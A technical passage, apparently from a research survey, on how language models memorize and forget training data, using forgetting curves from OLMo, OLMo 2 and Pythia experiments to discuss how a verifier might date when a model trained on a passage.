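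Extraction does not always follow the same trend. In the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of the 1,000 examples that the attack rated most likely to be members were members, but Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Conversely, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on new, ordinary data can make personal information from its earlier training extractable, an effect it calls assisted memorization. A verifier who finds that a model can suddenly recite a passage therefore can't conclude that the model has just trained on that passage.

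## New facts inserted into OLMo and the shape of the decay

To estimate from an example's loss when a model trained on it, a verifier has to know the shape of the forgetting curve between exposure and measurement. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps give only a few points on that curve and usually miss its peak. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured the curve after every training step. The researchers resumed training from saved OLMo checkpoints, inserted passages about fictional things, and tracked how the model's memory of them rose and faded. Ai2 described this experiment in its article on how models learn.

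### Invented facts in a resumed run

GPT-4 wrote 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, such as one about a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Each passage came with 15 probes, which are sentences with a short ending that the model has to predict. Five probes test memorization by repeating a sentence from the passage exactly. Another five reword those sentences but keep the endings, to test whether the model has learned the fact and not just the wording. The last five require the model to combine facts from several sentences, such as working out that the government's historic agreement was with the moon Deimos. The researchers recorded only the log-probability of the ending, not the per-example loss over a whole passage.

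They started from three checkpoints each of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models: an early one (about 170 billion tokens into training), a middle one (500 billion) and a late one (1.5 trillion). They restored the optimizer state and continued training on OLMo's own data with the original batch size of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens per step. They inserted 40 of the passages ten times each, once every 100 steps, with identical wording, and another 40 on the same schedule with different wording each time. They inserted the remaining 40 once, at the start. After 1,000 steps they stopped inserting passages and trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary data.

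### The sawtooth

The log-probability of the endings jumped after each insertion and then fell gradually until the next one, in a sawtooth pattern. For example, an ending might start at −6.00, rise to −5.70 after the first insertion, slip to −5.82 over the next 100 steps, and rise to −5.52 after the second. The model learns the fact because each gain is larger than the drop that follows it.

The gain was largest for exact sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for the combined facts. It was also larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. Later checkpoints learned no more from an insertion than earlier ones. Repeating identical text produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it but faster losses afterwards, and by step 2,000 the two groups had reached similar levels. A verifier who measured only at step 2,000 could not tell from the level whether the model had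 seen identical text or paraphrases.

The log-probability peaks a few steps after the insertion, because the optimizer spreads each correction over several updates. Chang and colleagues therefore counted time from the step with the highest log-probability in the 50 steps after the last insertion. If the readings fluctuate from step to step, the highest one will tend to lie above the true peak, which makes the early decline look somewhat steeper than it is.

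### The fitted formula

The researchers measured forgetting with a quantity they call retainability, the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak. If $\ell(t)$ is the log-probability at that point, $\ell_{\text{pre}}$ its value before the first insertion and $\ell(0)$ its value at the peak, then

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{pre}}}{\ell(0) - \ell_{\text{pre}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it has lost all of it. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, the average of $R$ fell along a nearly straight line, and the fitted formula is

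$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right), \qquad 0 < t_1 < t_2 < \tau, \quad R(\tau) = 0$$

Here $a$ is the decay constant, the share of the original gain that the model loses each time $t$ grows tenfold. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but its other numbers make sense only with base 10. With $a = 0.25$, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for exact and reworded sentences, and more than 65% for combined facts.

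Chang and colleagues call this a power law. That name is correct for the probability but not for the quantity they plotted. If the gain at the peak is $G$, measured in natural logarithms, the formula gives

$$p(t) = p_{\text{pre}} \left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)^{G a / \ln 10}$$

which is a power law for the probability $p$ of the ending. The log-probability itself, and therefore the loss, changes with the logarithm of time. For a gain of 1 and $a = 0.25$, the exponent is about 0.11, and the probability falls by 22% for every tenfold increase in steps.

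The formula cannot hold in the first few steps, where it gives a retained share above 1, and the measurements stop about 1,500 steps after the last insertion. For repeated passages in the middle 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, it gives a retained share of about 0.85 at step 10, 0.60 at step 100 and 0.31 at step 1,500. It reaches zero at about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens, which is nearly 17 times the longest interval measured.

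Chang and colleagues use this zero point to explain why models fail to learn rare facts. If a fact appears less than once every $\tau$ steps, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives. They note that the real threshold may differ from the fitted one. For the larger model, estimates of the zero point range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the probe and the kind of repetition.

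### How much the constant varies

The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from a separate run with 128 sequences per batch.

| Inserted text | Probe | Early | Middle | Late | Middle, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Exact sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Identical | Reworded | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Identical | Combined facts | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
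| Paraphrased | Exact sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased | Reworded | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrased | Combined facts | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The model mostly forgot more slowly when it had trained on paraphrases, and it remembered combined facts longer than exact sentences. The late checkpoint also forgot repeated text more slowly, seemingly because of its lower learning rate, since the difference disappeared when the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same constant rate. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the constants for the middle and late checkpoints were between 0.15 and 0.26. Its early checkpoint was so unstable that a straight line fitted poorly in nearly every case.

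The paper reports that facts were completely lost after dozens of times fewer tokens with the small batch. For exact sentences in repeated passages at the middle checkpoint, the number fell from about 105 billion to 2.8 billion. Most of this drop comes from counting in tokens, since a step with the small batch contains a sixteenth as many. Counted in steps, the time to complete loss fell only from about 25,000 to about 11,000. The small-batch run also started with a fresh optimizer state, which made its first steps unstable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

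The published uncertainty of each constant is only about 0.002, far less than the differences between rows and columns, so the precision of a single fit overstates how well a verifier would know the constant for a different run. All of these constants also describe passages that the model trained on ten times, while most passages in a large web dataset appear once or a few times.

### Curves that agree for 1,500 steps

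Other researchers describe forgetting with different curves. Tirumala and colleagues found that the changes in recall shrank exponentially towards the forgetting baseline. In the simple model of Jagielski and colleagues, the trace of an example also fades exponentially in the end, if the learning rate is fixed. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a study of image networks that learn ten tasks in turn, compares an exponential with a power law for the measured accuracy itself:

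$$m = \alpha e^{-\beta t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m = \alpha (1 + \gamma t)^{-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accuracy at the start, $\beta$ is the decay rate and $\gamma$ sets the time scale. This power law differs from the one in the OLMo experiment, where the logarithm of the probability falls along a straight line and eventually reaches its value before the fact was inserted. A power law for the retained gain would never reach zero.

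A good fit over a short range doesn't show which curve is right. The table compares the fitted line for repeated passages with a power law and an exponential that match it at steps 100 and 1,500.

| Steps since the peak | Logarithmic | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1,500 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 15,000 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

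The exponential differs clearly from the other two at step 10 and noticeably at step 500, so dense early measurements like those of Chang and colleagues are good evidence against a single exponential, though Chang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the fits. The logarithm and the power law differ by only 0.02 at step 500 but by a factor of three at step 15,000. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure many examples over tens of thousands of steps at a constant learning rate. They would also need a twin model that never trained on the inserted text, to subtract the general progress over that period.

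*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* fitted each curve to the first half of the measurements and judged it by how well it predicted the second half. This method suits the problem well because an extra parameter can always make a curve fit the first half more closely, but it doesn't automatically help the curve predict the second half.

*FOREVER* (2026) measured the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on old tasks while it trained on new ones. The loss rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps and about seven times more slowly later. This result doesn't help us choose between the curves in the table, because they all slow down with time.

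The logarithmic line must fail at some point, because it predicts that a passage will eventually fall below the level it had before the model trained on it. In the larger Pythia models, Lesci and colleagues found that the effect levelled off above zero at about 25,000 steps, where the OLMo line reaches zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass after another 2.3 trillion tokens, twice the largest zero point in the OLMo experiment. The line probably describes the first few thousand steps well but fits the tail poorly.

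### Measurements on OLMo 2

Later work on open models has mostly confirmed the shape without fitting a formula to it. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments running side by side. In one, they tracked individual batches of training data. A batch's likelihood spiked right after the model trained on it, then lost much of that gain. In another, they tested how often a model has to see a fact to know it when training ends. They inserted invented facts and adjusted their frequency every 1,000 steps to keep the likelihood on a target path. At the end, the model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly. Their software also works with OLMo 3, so other groups could repeat the test on it.

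Wei and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their *Hubble* models, on a coarser scale. In four runs with checkpoints every 2,000 steps, memorization of passages inserted 256 times grew until the last insertion and then declined.

Banaei and colleagues scored every document at checkpoints throughout a 23,852-update stage of OLMo 2's training, so their trajectories allow a quantitative check. Their percentages are relative to a peak measured an average of 495 updates after insertion. The last column rescales the 2024 OLMo line to the same starting point, using the middle checkpoint's constants for repeated passages and the midpoint of each interval.

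| Updates since insertion | Measured in OLMo 2 | Predicted from the 2024 line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% |

The agreement is surprisingly close given how much the two experiments differ, and part of it may be luck. The OLMo 2 documents were whole texts that the model trained on once, the learning rate fell to zero during the stage, and each update contained half as many tokens. Measuring the decay in tokens instead of steps changes the prediction to 76%, 50% and 28%, which is clearly worse.

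These three measurements also allow a rough version of the first-half, second-half test. Extrapolating from the first two points gives 14% for the last interval if the decline is logarithmic, 24% if it follows a power law and 9% if it is exponential. The measured 19% is halfway between the logarithmic and power-law predictions. However, the last interval includes only documents inserted early in the stage, when the learning rate was high, so the points do not describe exactly the same set of documents.

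### From a loss back to a date

Suppose that the remaining gain in log-probability is $y = c - b \ln t$. Here $c$ is the height of the curve after one step, and $b$ is the amount lost in each e-fold, that is, each time the number of steps grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$. Solving for the age gives

$$\hat t = e^{(c-y)/b}$$

An error of $s$ in $y$ therefore multiplies or divides the estimated age by $e^{s/b}$. In the OLMo experiment, $b = Ga/\ln 10$, so a gain of 0.9 and a decay constant of 0.25 give $b \approx 0.1$. If the error for one example is 0.2, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and an example that the model trained on 1,000 steps ago could easily appear to be 135 or 7,400 steps old.

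Averaging over 100 independent examples of the same age reduces the error to 0.02 and the factor to 1.2, which puts the estimate between about 820 and 1,220 steps. The verifier has to average the log-probabilities before converting them to an age. If the errors are normally distributed, averaging 100 separate age estimates would give a result 7.4 times too high on average, because overestimates are much larger in absolute terms than underestimates. When the examples differ in age, the average log-probability gives the geometric mean of their ages. For passages spread evenly over the last 1,000 steps, this is about 370 steps, compared with an arithmetic mean of 500.

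The OLMo 2 measurements suggest that these invented numbers are realistic, at least for some documents. Over the intervals in the table above, the effect fell by roughly a fifth of its measured peak in each e-fold. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, which peaked at 0.084 per token, this makes $b$ about 0.017. Individual document pairs varied around the average effect with a standard deviation of 0.031. If this spread applies to these documents, the factor is about 6 for a single document and 1.2 for 100. For documents inserted near the end, which peaked at 0.022, the factor is more than 1,000 for a single document and 2 for 100. These figures rely on comparison with a twin model, which an auditor would seldom have.

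### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Some errors shift all examples in the same direction. If every measurement contains a shared error $s_0$ and its own error $s$, the error of an average over $n$ examples is $\sqrt{s_0^2 + s^2/n}$, which never falls below $s_0$. With a shared error of 0.05 and $b = 0.1$, the age stays uncertain by a factor of about 1.65, however many examples the verifier adds. Differences between kinds of text are a likely source of shared error. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

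If 100 passages consist of 20 groups of five near-duplicates, the errors within each group largely coincide, so the average is only about as accurate as one over 20 independent examples. The factor then rises from 1.2 to about 1.6. A near-copy later in the training data also restarts the forgetting curve, which makes it look as if the model saw the original more recently than it did. Adding examples doesn't correct this if the whole collection has such copies, as popular news stories often do.

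The choice of constants adds further error to the estimated age. If the model has kept 35% of the original gain, the constants for repeated passages in the middle OLMo checkpoint give an age of 1,000 steps. The constants for the late checkpoint give about 1,650 steps, or about 3,100 for paraphrased passages. Uncertainty about the height of the peak has the same effect as a shared measurement error, and the verifier can observe the peak only if a checkpoint happens to follow the exposure closely.

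The right constant may also depend on what the model trains on next. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained models on one fact and then on ten others. When they taught the later facts through varied examples, the models kept between 44% and 48% of what they had learned about the first. Teaching the later facts through repeated statements reduced this by about 38 percentage points on average. How the researchers taught the first fact mattered much less. Two passages of the same age could therefore have faded by different amounts if different text followed them.

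A verifier who holds a committed checkpoint, its optimizer state and the training code could measure the constants directly by resuming training from that checkpoint with marked passages inserted, as Chang and colleagues did. Their 2,500 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model took about three days on eight GPUs. The resumed run would have the right learning rate and batch size, and also the right competing text if the claimed data are genuine.

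Comparing two segments at the same checkpoint is easier than dating either of them, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. With $b = 0.1$ and 100 examples from each, segments that are 1,000 and 2,000 steps old differ by 0.069, about two and a half times the error of the comparison. If they are 100,000 and 101,000 steps old, the difference shrinks to 0.001, and the verifier would need more than 300,000 examples from each for it to be twice the error. A 1,000-step segment of Pythia has enough sequences for that, but a 0.001 difference caused by the kind of text would then be enough to reverse the order.

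## Benchmark questions in OLMo and late training data in OLMo 2

Chang and colleagues' OLMo models forgot at different speeds depending on the checkpoint, the batch size and the learning rate. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied such influences more systematically. Test questions often leak into training data, and a model that has trained on a question may answer it better than its general ability would suggest. The researchers wanted to know how long that advantage lasts.

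They trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks at random positions, with 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies of each question. (The results section lists 32 copies, but the methods section lists 36.) They held out another 10,000 questions and measured overfitting as the gap in accuracy between inserted and held-out questions.

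The comparison fails if training on one question helps a model answer another. Many benchmark questions were near-copies of each other, so the researchers removed the duplicates first. They then tested a heavily contaminated model and a clean one on 10,000 questions that neither had trained on. The contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, so training on some of the remaining questions helped little with the others.

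### Model size, data and repetition

Bordt and colleagues measure training data in multiples of the amount recommended by the Chinchilla rule, roughly 20 tokens per model parameter. The rule is named after a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One "Chinchilla" is 2.5 billion tokens for the 124-million-parameter model. Many developers now train on far more than the rule recommends. OLMo-7B's 2.46 trillion tokens are 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount.

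When each model trained on exactly one Chinchilla, with the copies scattered over the whole run, even four copies of a question raised accuracy considerably:

| Model size | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
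| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

With the training data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies gave the smallest model an advantage of 5 percentage points and the largest an advantage of 20. More training data reduced the advantage. For the smallest model, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points after two Chinchillas of data and no measurable advantage after 15.

In preliminary tests, a single copy usually changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error. Accuracy is too coarse a measure for a verifier to date passages that appeared once.

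### Five Chinchillas of clean text

When copies are scattered through training, researchers can't tell forgetting from too few repetitions. In another experiment, they therefore inserted the questions only between the first and second Chinchilla of a 124-million-parameter run, then continued training on clean text. The gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions peaked at the end of the insertion period and then narrowed. After one more Chinchilla, the model was still better at the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After five, or about 24,000 steps, it had no advantage, even on questions with 144 copies.

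Bordt and colleagues call these questions completely forgotten, meaning that the accuracy difference has disappeared. A model answers a question correctly if it gives the right option the highest likelihood, so a small remaining gain in that likelihood changes the score only when two options are nearly tied. A difference in loss could therefore remain, and a verifier could detect it with enough questions.

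The result also seems to conflict with the forgetting baseline that Tirumala and colleagues found. To test whether a lack of new text could explain the difference, Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment but, after the second Chinchilla, trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, about the size of WikiText-103. Forgetting then levelled off above zero, which suggests that the baseline in the WikiText runs came at least partly from repeated data. A verifier therefore has to know whether a developer repeated the data after the exposure, and how often.

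In the runs with scattered copies, the model overfitted least on questions whose copies happened to fall early in training. It overfitted most on questions whose copies were spread evenly over the run, more than on questions whose copies were concentrated near the end. Tirumala and colleagues found that the interval between exposures made little difference, but they trained their model repeatedly on a small corpus.

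### Four benchmarks in OLMo

To test larger models, Bordt and colleagues continued training from intermediate OLMo checkpoints. They inserted four copies of every question from four benchmarks into the 7-billion-parameter model's training data, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 steps on ordinary data, or about 105 billion tokens, removed 87% of that gain. On two of the benchmarks the model was no longer significantly better than before the insertion, and on the other two it kept an advantage of about 2 points. The 1-billion-parameter model gained 15 points and lost 96% of that gain in roughly 3,500 steps.

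The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters. When the researchers stretched the smaller model's curve by that factor, the two curves matched closely, so the number of tokens needed for forgetting seemed proportional to model size. This rule is promising for converting one curve into another, but it rests on two models. The logarithmic fits of Chang and colleagues are compatible with it but don't confirm it. For exact sentences at the middle checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, the fits reach zero after about 13 or 40 billion tokens, depending on how the researchers inserted the passages. The larger model's figure for repeated passages, 105 billion tokens, is roughly eight or three times as large.

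### How weight decay shrinks an update

The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, a variant of Adam that also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This pull is called weight decay. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay setting and $\hat g_t$ the correction that Adam computes from the batch, then

$$\theta_t = (1-\gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \gamma_t\,\hat g_t$$

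Applying this rule from the first step to the last gives the final weights as a sum of the starting weights and all the updates, each shrunk by every later step:

$$\theta_T = w_0^T\,\theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^T\,\gamma_t\,\hat g_t, \qquad w_t^T = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

Bordt and colleagues call $w_t^T$ the cumulative weight decay. It is the fraction of the update at step $t$ that directly survives in the final weights. Because $\gamma_i\lambda$ is tiny, $w_t^T$ is very close to $e^{-\lambda S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. The decay therefore depends on the accumulated learning rate, so a thousand steps at half the rate shrink an update about as much as five hundred at the full rate.

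With a weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each step multiplies the imprint of an earlier update by 0.99997. The imprint is still at 97% after 1,000 steps and at 47% after 25,000. To find when it falls below a fraction $\epsilon$, the researchers prove that it is enough to wait

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\lambda\,\gamma_{\text{avg}}}$$

steps, where $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average learning rate over the wait. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, this gives about 100,000 steps in the example. If the developer doubles either the weight decay or the learning rate, it takes half as long.

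### Why forgetting outruns weight decay

Real forgetting is much faster than the weight decay in the example above. According to the line that Chang and colleagues fitted to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 31% of the gain in log-probability remains after 1,500 steps, while weight decay would still leave 96% of the update. The two percentages measure different quantities, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

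Bordt and colleagues tested the link between weight decay and forgetting by continuing to train the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with weight decay settings of 0.1, 1, 5 and 50. The model forgot faster at higher settings. The whole decline was visible within about 120 steps at the highest setting, compared with tens of thousands at the lowest. In all four runs, the loss advantage of the questions with 144 copies shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay.

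Weight decay isn't necessary for forgetting. In a run without it, the model forgot a great deal, though somewhat more slowly, and a significant accuracy advantage remained after five Chinchillas.

The formula accounts only for how weight decay shrinks an update over time. Later updates also change the weights that hold the memory, and many of them raise the loss on the old passage. Eichin and colleagues attribute the forgetting of duplicated sequences in Pythia to such conflicting updates. Such forgetting doesn't require weight decay, which would explain why the run without it also forgot.

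Weight decay may also speed up overwriting indirectly. It keeps the weights from growing, so an update of a given size changes them by a larger proportion. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that weight decay keeps this proportion, called the effective learning rate, higher early in training. The study measured overall loss, not forgetting, so the link to overwriting is a conjecture.

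Weight decay also affects memorization in finished models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the amount by which a model's validation loss exceeded its average loss on its training data shrank steadily as weight decay increased. This difference is the average memorization score of the whole training set, so a verifier should expect lower scores from an honest run with high weight decay.

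Bordt and colleagues could compute the cumulative weight decay for runs too large to repeat, because it depends only on published settings. They found that it wipes out the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training and, if the developers used a weight decay of 0.1, from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. They conclude that these models have likely forgotten that data, but describe the method as a heuristic.

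Kuditipudi and colleagues' test limits that conclusion, since it could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass after another 2.3 trillion tokens. Early data also influences the weights from which all later updates start, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that this indirect influence can outlast the update itself. A trace that takes hundreds of millions of tokens of text to detect would not show up in their benchmark questions. They also warn that random strings and other unique text may fade differently from benchmark questions.

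### The last phase of OLMo 2

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a short 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines a much larger model, OLMo 2 13B. The researchers used checkpoints from its training to compare the likelihood of training sequences with their extractability. They found that data from the final phase, when the learning rate falls, was significantly more extractable than earlier data, although the model had trained on it fewer times in total.

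The scale of the run makes this plausible. Walsh and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens before the final phase, about 19 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Most of that data was followed by trillions of tokens that could overwrite it, while the final phase used mixes of only 100 or 300 billion tokens.

But early and late data differ in more than recency. According to LLM-jp (2025), a Japanese research consortium, the 100-billion-token mix contained two copies of a collection of mathematical text and of posts from StackExchange, and the 300-billion-token mix contained four. Repetition within the final phase may therefore explain part of the effect. So may the kind of text, because an extraction test also counts passages that the model could have completed without training on them. Filtered web text would be the fairest basis for a comparison because it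 makes up about half of each mix and neither mix repeats it.

The effect agrees with older evidence from the Amber model. *LLM360* (2023) divided Amber's training data into chunks and measured how well each checkpoint could reproduce them. The most recent chunk always scored clearly higher than the others. A chunk's score fell a little as training continued but then rose again, which may reflect repeated text or the model's general progress. Scores for old data can therefore rise without any new exposure, and a verifier who took a rise as a sign of recent exposure would get the date wrong.

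### Averaged models that recite more

Ai2 trained the 13-billion-parameter model through the final phase four times, three times on the smaller mix and once on the larger one, then averaged the weights. The workshop paper found that averaged models had losses that suggested less overfitting, but that training data was often easier to extract from them than from any of the individual models.

The two measures can diverge because extraction depends on which token ranks first. Suppose three models each give the right token a probability of 0.45, but each gives 0.50 to a different wrong token. None of them continues the passage correctly. If averaging the weights has roughly the same effect as averaging the predictions, which is more likely when the models have similar weights, the averaged model still gives the right token 0.45 but gives no wrong token more than about 0.20. It now continues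 the passage correctly, although its loss on that token has not improved. If averaging also lowers the loss on unseen text, as developers hope, the difference between training and validation loss shrinks. This is one possible explanation for both findings.

Other experiments found the opposite effect, but they averaged models that had trained on different data. *Cheap Forgetting* fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on text containing 100 random 16-digit numbers, then averaged it in equal parts with the original model. Extraction of the numbers fell from 97% to zero. Only one of those two models had trained on the numbers, whereas the OLMo 2 models trained on largely the same sources. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) found a similar pattern for skills, with averaged models keeping the skills that all the original models shared and mostly losing the others. If this holds for passages too, averaging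 would preserve what every model had memorized and erase what only one had. A developer could then remove much of the evidence of an undeclared dataset by training only one of the models on it before averaging.

Averaging checkpoints is now common, even within a single run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final base model that averages the last six checkpoints, taken 25 steps apart, with larger weights for the later ones. If a passage entered training between the fourth and fifth of these checkpoints, four of the six would have no trace of it, and an average with equal weights would keep only about a third of its effect on the model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports averaging over a window of 500 billion tokens, partly to avoid special runs with a falling learning rate when evaluating checkpoints. Such an average doesn't belong to any single step, so a verifier can't place it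 on a forgetting curve and needs the checkpoints that went into it.

### A lower peak that lasts longer

In the OLMo 2 study, memorization was strongest for the latest training data. But Choi and colleagues found that the loss signal in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model weakened late in training. Both results are compatible with a falling learning rate, which reduces how much the model memorizes at each step and how much of that later steps erase.

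The OLMo 2 1B experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which the learning rate fell steadily to zero, separates the two effects. The table compares their measurements with the effect expected from weight decay alone, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 and a starting learning rate of 0.0004.

| | Inserted before update 4,000 | Inserted after update 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed learning rate at a typical insertion | 0.00037 | 0.00003 |
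| Measured peak (gain per token) | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Share that would survive weight decay alone | 67% | over 99% |
| Share of the measured peak that survived | 21% | 82% |

Under these assumptions, weight decay explains only part of the forgetting of early documents, so later updates must have caused most of it by overwriting what the model had memorized.

Choi and colleagues compared each segment with the checkpoint right after it, which measures the peak. In a model with 70 million parameters the peaks are small, and a lower learning rate can push them below the normal variation between passages. The OLMo 2 study measured the effect that remained much later. Suppose that a passage from the main phase had a peak of 0.08 and has kept 1% of it after trillions of tokens, while a passage from the final phase had a peak of 0.02 and has kept 80%. The remaining effect is then 20 times larger for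 the late passage, despite its lower peak.

The two studies also differ in other ways, and their effects can't be separated without further experiments. One model is nearly 200 times larger than the other. Choi and colleagues measured loss, while the OLMo 2 result concerns extraction, and the late Pythia segments were in their second pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model kept a clear loss signal to the end, so the weakening may be due more to small model size than to late training.

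### Settings needed to read a curve

A wrong assumption about the learning rate can severely distort the estimated date, because the rate affects both the height of the peak and the speed of the decline. Suppose a verifier assumes a peak of 1.0 and measures a remaining gain of 0.3. On the fitted line for repeated passages in the middle OLMo checkpoint, this gives an age of about 1,600 steps. If the learning rate at the exposure was half of what the verifier assumed, and the peak was therefore 0.5, the model has kept 60% of its gain and the age is about 100 steps.

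The verifier can't infer the learning rate schedule from the model's quality. Walsh and colleagues tried several peak learning rates for OLMo 2 and found that a higher rate made the main phase worse but made the final phase more effective by exactly the same amount. Two runs could therefore perform similarly overall after very different amounts of forgetting. The schedule has to be part of the training record, and the verifier can check it by retraining a segment, since at half the declared rate the weights would normally move a different distance between checkpoints.

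Batch size determines how to convert steps into tokens. One step of A.X K2 processes about 64 million tokens, compared with 4.2 million for the first OLMo models, so a passage makes up a much smaller share of each update and far more text follows it in the same number of steps. Neither steps nor tokens give a universal timescale for forgetting, since the fitted time to complete forgetting changed in both units when Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth.

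Accumulated learning rate might work better as a clock. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss on Spanish was inversely proportional to the rate, so the product of the two stayed constant. Lowering the rate in the second phase also reduced forgetting of English, until further cuts no longer helped. These were tiny models that switched languages, and nobody has tested whether accumulated learning rate also lines up the forgetting curves of single passages in large runs.

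A forgetting curve fitted on one run can apply to another if the runs have similar settings, as with the Pythia models, which share their data, order and schedule. Between the first OLMo models and OLMo 2, the fitted line transferred only after it was rescaled to a measured peak. The curve's shape seems to transfer better than its height or speed, so a verifier should measure the height and speed by resuming the audited run with marked passages inserted.

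The resumed run has to follow the original learning rate schedule. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), researchers continued training from different checkpoints of the same models at a fixed learning rate. Later checkpoints forgot more, and in the SmolLM model forgetting rose suddenly when the original schedule had started to lower the rate. The researchers attribute this to sharpness, because the loss reacts more strongly to small changes in the weights after the rate has fallen. A verifier who resumed from such a checkpoint at a constant rate would measure a curve that falls too fast and underestimate the age of every passage in the real run.

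## Sequences that do not follow the average curve

A verifier can measure the height and speed of a forgetting curve by resuming the audited run with marked passages, but that curve is an average over many passages. A verifier with one disputed document also needs to know how closely a single sequence follows the average. Researchers who tracked individual sequences across checkpoints found that many stayed memorized, while others were forgotten and later memorized again.

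### Complex sequences seen once

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Amber model. They chose sequences from early in each model's deduplicated training data instead of inserting their own, and kept only complex sequences that the model had seen once. They compressed each sequence with zlib, a standard compression program, and counted it as complex if the result was more than 0.8 times the original length. This removes lists of numbers and repeated patterns, which models memorize easily but which rarely contain anything sensitive. In a rerun they also dropped every sequence that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example.

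Strict extractability treats a passage as forgotten after one wrong token. Duan, Khona and colleagues instead gave the model 32 tokens, let it generate the next 64, and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the true text. A count of 0 is perfect recitation, and 64 means nothing matches.

Counts for individual sequences went up and down across 12 Pythia checkpoints, from step 10,000 to step 43,000, and across a long stretch of the Amber run, but the average showed no trend. Between neighbouring checkpoints, sequences moved towards the true text about as often as away from it. In a random walk, the spread of the counts would grow with every checkpoint. The spread stayed constant, and a test rejected the random walk with $p$ below $10^{-8}$.

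That test is weaker evidence of stable memory than its $p$-value suggests. A count that cannot exceed 64 could never have followed a random walk for long. Most of the sequences were also not memorized, so the average mainly describes text that the model could not recite. The edit count can also stay flat while the loss is still rising. According to the line that other researchers fitted to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a passage seen at step 5,000 would lose about 22% of its original gain between steps 10,000 and 43,000. If the model was far from reciting the passage, that decline would barely change the count.

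### Sequences that disappear and return

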